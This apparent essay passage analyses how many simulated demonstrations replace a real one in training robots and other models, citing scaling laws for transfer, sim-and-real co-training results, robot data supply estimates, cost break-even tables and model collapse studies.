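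That is an average, but a developer deciding whether to simulate more data needs to know how many real demonstrations the next simulated one would replace. To get enough trials, Wei and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real world. The robot's error in choosing actions was roughly proportional to S^(−0.285) × R^(−0.587), where S and R are the numbers of simulated and real demonstrations. Adding 1% more simulated data therefore reduces the error about as much as adding 0.49% more real data (0.285/0.587), so the next simulated demonstration replaces about 0.49 × R/S real ones. They also fitted a law for the test loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, measured on new demonstrations. Its exponents, 0.332 for simulated data and 0.397 for real data, are more favourable to simulation. The table applies both laws to a robot with 50 real demonstrations.

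| Simulated demonstrations so far | Further ones that replace one real demonstration, by action error | The same, by test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 82 | 48 |
| 4,000 | 165 | 96 |

Real data have diminishing returns too. If the robot already had 150 real demonstrations, it would learn less from the next one, so a third as many simulated demonstrations would replace it.

Both laws are probably too optimistic about large amounts of simulated data. They imply that more data always reduces the error, but success rates levelled off, and the action error seemed to start levelling off too. To find out why, Wei and colleagues looked for the training examples that most resembled each action the robot took. When the robot operated in the real world, most of these were real demonstrations, even though the training data contained ten times as many simulated ones. The robot seemed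 to rely on simulated examples mainly for positions that the real demonstrations had missed, so more simulation adds little once those gaps are filled.

### Laws of transfer

The same question arises whenever a model trains on plentiful data of one kind and then on scarce data of another. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) studied language models trained first on English text and then on Python code. The text corresponds to plentiful simulated data and the code to scarce real data.

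They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed to perform equally well without the text. When Python was scarce, they found that

D_T = 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38,

where F is the number of characters of Python used in training and N is the number of parameters in the model. In their example, a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python. Having learned from text first was worth about 1,000 times as much Python again (the formula gives about 500 times). The text contained 24 billion characters, so each one replaced roughly a hundredth of a character of Python.

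A tenfold increase in Python data raises D_T, the amount of Python data the text is worth, by a factor of only 1.5. The benefit of the text relative to the Python data therefore shrinks by a factor of 6.6. Replacing half of the text with programs in other languages helped because they resemble Python more closely. According to the fitted laws, this replacement makes D_T about four times as large for the 40-million-parameter model.

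Transfer can also be harmful, which makes the exchange rate negative. Hernandez and colleagues found that very small models trained on plenty of Python did better if they had not trained on text first. They call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to leave the model less able to adapt.

Their formula doesn't show the effect of adding more text, because they kept the amount fixed. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, varied the cheap data instead. They trained networks on computer-generated pictures of objects in random scenes, then on a small number of real photographs, and measured the error on other real photographs. With n synthetic pictures, it was approximately

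error = D × n^(−α) + C.

D and α determine how quickly adding synthetic pictures reduces the error, and C, the transfer gap, is the error that remains however many are added. Suppose D = 1, α = 0.5 and C = 0.1. The error is 0.2 with 100 pictures, 0.11 with 10,000 and 0.101 with a million. A developer who needs an error of 0.09 cannot reach it by generating more pictures of the same kind.

Real photographs do lower the floor. The full law for s real photographs is

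error = δ(γ + n^(−α)) × s^(−β),

where δ, γ and β are further constants. However many synthetic pictures one adds, they are worth at most a fixed multiple of the real photographs. If β is 0.5 and unlimited synthetic pictures would halve the error, for example, they are worth the same as four times as many photographs. Someone with 1,000 photographs gains the equivalent of 3,000 more, whether she generates a billion pictures or a trillion.

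The developer can also lower the floor by changing the pictures or the network. The transfer gap was smaller for larger networks and for networks trained on pictures with more objects and more varied lighting and backgrounds, although the extra variety slowed their learning. Adding textures to the objects made the gap larger, perhaps because the networks learned to recognise textures instead of shapes. Rendering the pictures took 200 of about 1,700 GPU-days, while the first stage of training took 1,300, so eliminating the rendering time would have saved little compute.

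Later work supports the general form of this law. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits nearly the same formula, including a transfer gap, to a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that the amount of first-stage data affected performance on visual tasks more than model size did, and much more than the amount of final-task data did. For Wei and colleagues' robot, however, final-task data had the larger exponent. Which kind of data matters more seems to depend on the task and on how well the first-stage data match it.

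### Training robots on both kinds of data

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested co-training on six robot tasks. In co-training, one model learns from simulated and real data together. A robot arm in a kitchen put objects in a sink or a cupboard and closed a cupboard door, with 50 real demonstrations per task. A humanoid robot moved a cup, put a milk carton on a shelf and tipped a ball into a bowl, with 20 real demonstrations per task.

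Some of the simulated data came from "digital cousins", which are loose copies of the real tasks with the same types of object and similar camera positions. The rest came from simulations designed without these tasks in mind.

| Training data | Average success on the real robots |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45% |
| Real and general simulations | 77% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81% |
| All three | 83% |

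The 77% may be slightly too high, since the six results listed for that method average 73.5%. Success at closing the door rose from 10% to 100%, which accounts for about 40% of the total improvement. The average on the other five tasks still rose from 52% to 80%.

The comparison leaves out some of the human work. For each kitchen task, people gave 50 demonstrations on the real robot and another 100 in the simulator, which a program adapted and recombined into 10,000. A developer who mostly pays for people's time would want to know whether another 100 real demonstrations would have worked as well. The humanoid results are more persuasive because ten demonstrations in the simulator produced 1,000 simulated ones per task, which raised average success from 60% to 83%.

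Adding simulated data also brought diminishing returns here. On the sink task, the first 500 simulated demonstrations raised success from 44% to 53%, and the next 9,500 raised it to 67%, so each later demonstration added about a twelfth as much on average. But in a larger test with four variations of a task and 4,000 simulated demonstrations, simulated data still helped when the robot had 400 real demonstrations.

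Developers also have to choose how often the model sees each kind of data during training. For moving the cup, Maddukuri and colleagues got their highest success rate, 95%, by drawing 99% of the training examples from simulation. Raising that share to 99.9% reduced success to 60%, slightly below the result without any simulation. Wei and colleagues also saw performance drop sharply as the real share approached zero. They found that mixing the two kinds of data worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards. *HyperSim* (2026) takes a similar approach, with far more simulated than real data and a simulated share just below 100%.

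In Wei and colleagues' experiments with two simulators, removing the differences in physics improved success by 15.5%. Making the images identical while the physics still differed made the robot perform slightly worse, apparently because it could no longer tell which simulator it was in and which actions would work there. Adding a label that identified the simulator restored its performance. For pushing objects, money is probably better spent on accurate contact physics than on perfect images, but this may not hold for tasks that depend more on recognising objects.

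Simulated data was especially useful for situations missing from the real demonstrations. In Maddukuri and colleagues' tests with new objects, adding simulated data raised the humanoid's success rate from 10% to 80% and the kitchen arm's from 33% to 50%. This is a reason not to rely on a single ratio to compare the value of simulated and real data. Another 50 real demonstrations with the same red cup might have taught the humanoid very little about other cups.

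### The price and supply of real experience

Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported as of August 2025 contained about one year of experience, collected in under a year. He calculates that robots would need 100,000 years to catch up at that rate.

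The supply has grown quickly since then. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of training data from physical work by people and machines. For its next model, GEN-1, Generalist claims half a million hours, or 57 years. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 11 years.

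But much of this may not be robot experience in the strict sense. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, Generalist relied on "data hands", pincers that people wear while they work. The pincers record real contact with real objects, but a person's arm moves them, so the recordings don't show how a robot's motors would respond.

The gap looks less daunting in dollars than in years. Suppose an hour of remote-controlled practice costs $50 for the operator, the robot and resetting the scene. Then 100,000 years would cost $44 billion, less than five times what Anthropic spent on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A hundred thousand robots working around the clock could collect it in a year, which would be a large project but not an impossible one. Robots also may not need as many years of experience as language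 models needed of text, especially since many robot models already start from models trained on text and images.

Robots that do useful work can collect data almost for free. Goldberg says that parcel-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million parcels. He proposes using traditional engineering to make robots reliable enough for such jobs, then using their data to teach them related skills. But the data lacks variety, so a robot won't learn to cook from sorting parcels, however long it does so.

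### When simulation pays

The break-even formula gives very different results for cheap and costly tasks. The table compares pushing a block, which is cheap, with a self-driving car's emergency stop for a pedestrian, which is costly to practice because it needs a test track and a moving dummy. The prices are illustrative assumptions.

| | Pushing a block | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| One real attempt | $1 | $1,000 |
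| Simulating one attempt | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Training on one attempt | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Building the simulator | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Simulated attempts | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Exchange rate needed to break even | 5 | 0.002 |

Wei and colleagues' results imply an exchange rate of about 0.05 real demonstrations per simulated one for pushing a block, which is a hundred times too low to justify building a simulator for that task alone. At these prices, the developer would spend over $10,000 to avoid collecting 100 real demonstrations that cost about $100. Once the simulator existed, it would save about $60 per task, so the developer would have to use it for over 160 similar tasks to recover the cost of building it.

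Even with a free simulator, the developer should at some point stop adding simulated demonstrations, because each one costs 2 cents to generate and train on. With 50 real demonstrations, the fitted laws imply that the value of another simulated one falls below 2 cents somewhere between 1,200 and 2,100.

For the emergency stop, simulation is cheaper even if it takes 470 simulated attempts to replace one real one. If each simulated attempt were worth 0.01 real ones, a million of them, costing about $2.1 million, would replace 10,000 real attempts costing $10 million. But confirming that rate would require a fair number of real attempts. Also, if the simulated pedestrians never hesitate or turn back as real ones do, the car's error rate will eventually stop falling, however much simulation is added. It would then make sense to spend some of the savings on recordings of real pedestrians.

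### Recordings as a world already computed

Existing text and video record the real world, so nobody has to pay to simulate what they show. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Generating that much with a 10-billion-parameter world model would cost $2.1 billion, at the $60,000 per simulated year estimated earlier. Real video also has correct physics, including that of cloth, liquids and crowds, and it shows human behaviour that no programmer could have written down.

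A recording can't respond to the learner's actions, and it can mislead the learner about causes. For example, patients who received the strongest drug may have died most often because doctors gave it to the sickest, and a learner that only reads the records could conclude that the drug kills.

A small mistake can also take a learner that imitates recordings into a situation they don't cover. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A learner that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in familiar situations can lose the equivalent of 10 steps over a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 steps if it could recover immediately from every mistake. Practice in a world that responds to its actions would teach it to recover.

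In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that imitation can make an agent competent in many fields but can't take it far beyond what people already know. They also think developers are running out of high-quality human data. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience over long periods, with rewards based on measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, instead of human opinions of their answers.

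Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The checker is an exact environment, responds quickly and costs little to run. An agent that learned from the exam marks of students it advised would wait months for feedback, and the marks would depend on many things besides its advice. Silver and Sutton make a strong case that acting can teach an agent things recordings can't, but AlphaProof's success doesn't show that experience will be as useful where feedback is slow and noisy.

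### Model collapse

Generated data are riskier when a model trains on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this several times. Rare content disappeared first, and later models became repetitive. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits of different colours.

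Suppose a program estimates the average and variance of mug weights from 100 real mugs, then generates 100 simulated mugs from those estimates for the next program to learn from, and each later program does the same. With the standard maximum-likelihood formula, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 generations it is 37% of the original, and after 500 it is under 1%, so the mugs all weigh nearly the same.

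Keeping real data largely prevents model collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues retained 10% of the original text, the models deteriorated only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all earlier data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that in linear regression, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if the data accumulate. The error stays bounded because the new data make up only 1/i of the total in generation i, so their noise adds only 1/i² times the initial error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64. The team saw the same pattern in neural networks that generated text, images and molecules.

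This reply addresses the fear of runaway decline, but it doesn't show that generated data is as good as real data. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This limit is similar to the floor that Mikami and colleagues found.

A hand-written simulator's errors are fixed, so they don't grow from one generation of agents to the next. Errors are more likely to grow in a learned world model that trains on its own videos. An outside check can also limit them. For example, AlphaProof can safely learn from its own proofs because a checker rejects the wrong ones.

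### Can anything replace real robot data?

Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes such as simulation, videos of people and hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but not replace them. A skill learned from a substitute carries over to a real robot only if it works in both settings and the model treats the settings as alike. He expects less to carry over as models improve, because they get better at telling the settings apart. Developers could hide the differences from the model, but that would also hide information it needs to act well.

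Wei and colleagues' results support part of Levine's argument. Hiding the visual differences between simulation and reality hurt performance when the physics differed. But their best policies could distinguish the two and still benefited from simulated data, so that ability doesn't prevent transfer. The transfer laws also count against Levine's prediction about better models. Hernandez and colleagues found that a model ten times as large gains 2.4 times as much effective data from text, and Mikami and colleagues found smaller transfer gaps in larger networks. Neither study involved robots, so a large co-training experiment with models of several sizes would be a better test.

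Some readers of Levine's essay thought he had avoided the practical question of how much real data a robot needs. One compared substitutes for real data to tennis drills, which can give a player most of her skill before she faces strong opponents. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell simulated data from real data.

Levine is optimistic about real data partly because he, like Goldberg, expects robots to gather it while working. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* gives 2030 as Levine's median estimate for robots that can run a household by themselves. Goldberg is less willing to name a date. He considers simulation good enough for flying and walking but unreliable for handling objects, and he thinks nobody will soon be able to extract sufficiently precise hand movements from ordinary video. The Robot Report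 describes a wider dispute among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on traditional engineering. Goldberg proposes combining the two.

Other researchers expect more from human recordings. Joel Jang argues in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026) that human experience is the only data source that can grow large enough for general physical intelligence. Eric Jang thinks a model can learn general abilities from broad data from other sources, and then needs only a little data from the robot it will control. He points out that these sources have become steadily less like the target robot, moving from other robots to hand-held grippers and then to first-person video.

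The best evidence for simulation is MolmoBot, which learned from simulated demonstrations and beat a model trained on real robot data at simple object handling. This contradicts any claim that robots always need real demonstrations of a task, but not Levine's weaker claim that real data will be necessary for the widest range of skills. MolmoBot's success was limited to simple handling, and its network had already learned from real images. For now, most developers can use both kinds of data, with simulation where contact is simple or accidents are costly, and real data where the simulator is known to be wrong.

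### When the result is what one wants to know

Laboratory science is a harder case because scientists often run experiments to learn something that nobody could have put into a simulator. If biologists don't know whether a compound damages the liver, a simulated liver can only return what its equations and training data imply. Simulated data may be worth nothing for that question, since even a million runs won't reveal a mechanism that the simulator's designers left out.

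Simulation can still produce new knowledge when scientists know the laws but haven't worked out their consequences. A quantum calculation may correctly predict the properties of a molecule that nobody has made. Recorded experiments can also support predictions about similar cases. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

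Even an unreliable simulator can help a scientist choose which experiments to do. Suppose testing a compound costs $1,000 and 1% of compounds work, so each success costs $100,000 on average. A program screens 10,000 compounds for $1 each and picks 100, of which five work. Screening costs $10,000 and testing the 100 costs $100,000, so each success now costs $22,000. The simulation has cut the cost per success by almost 80%, and the scientist still tests every compound they decide to use.
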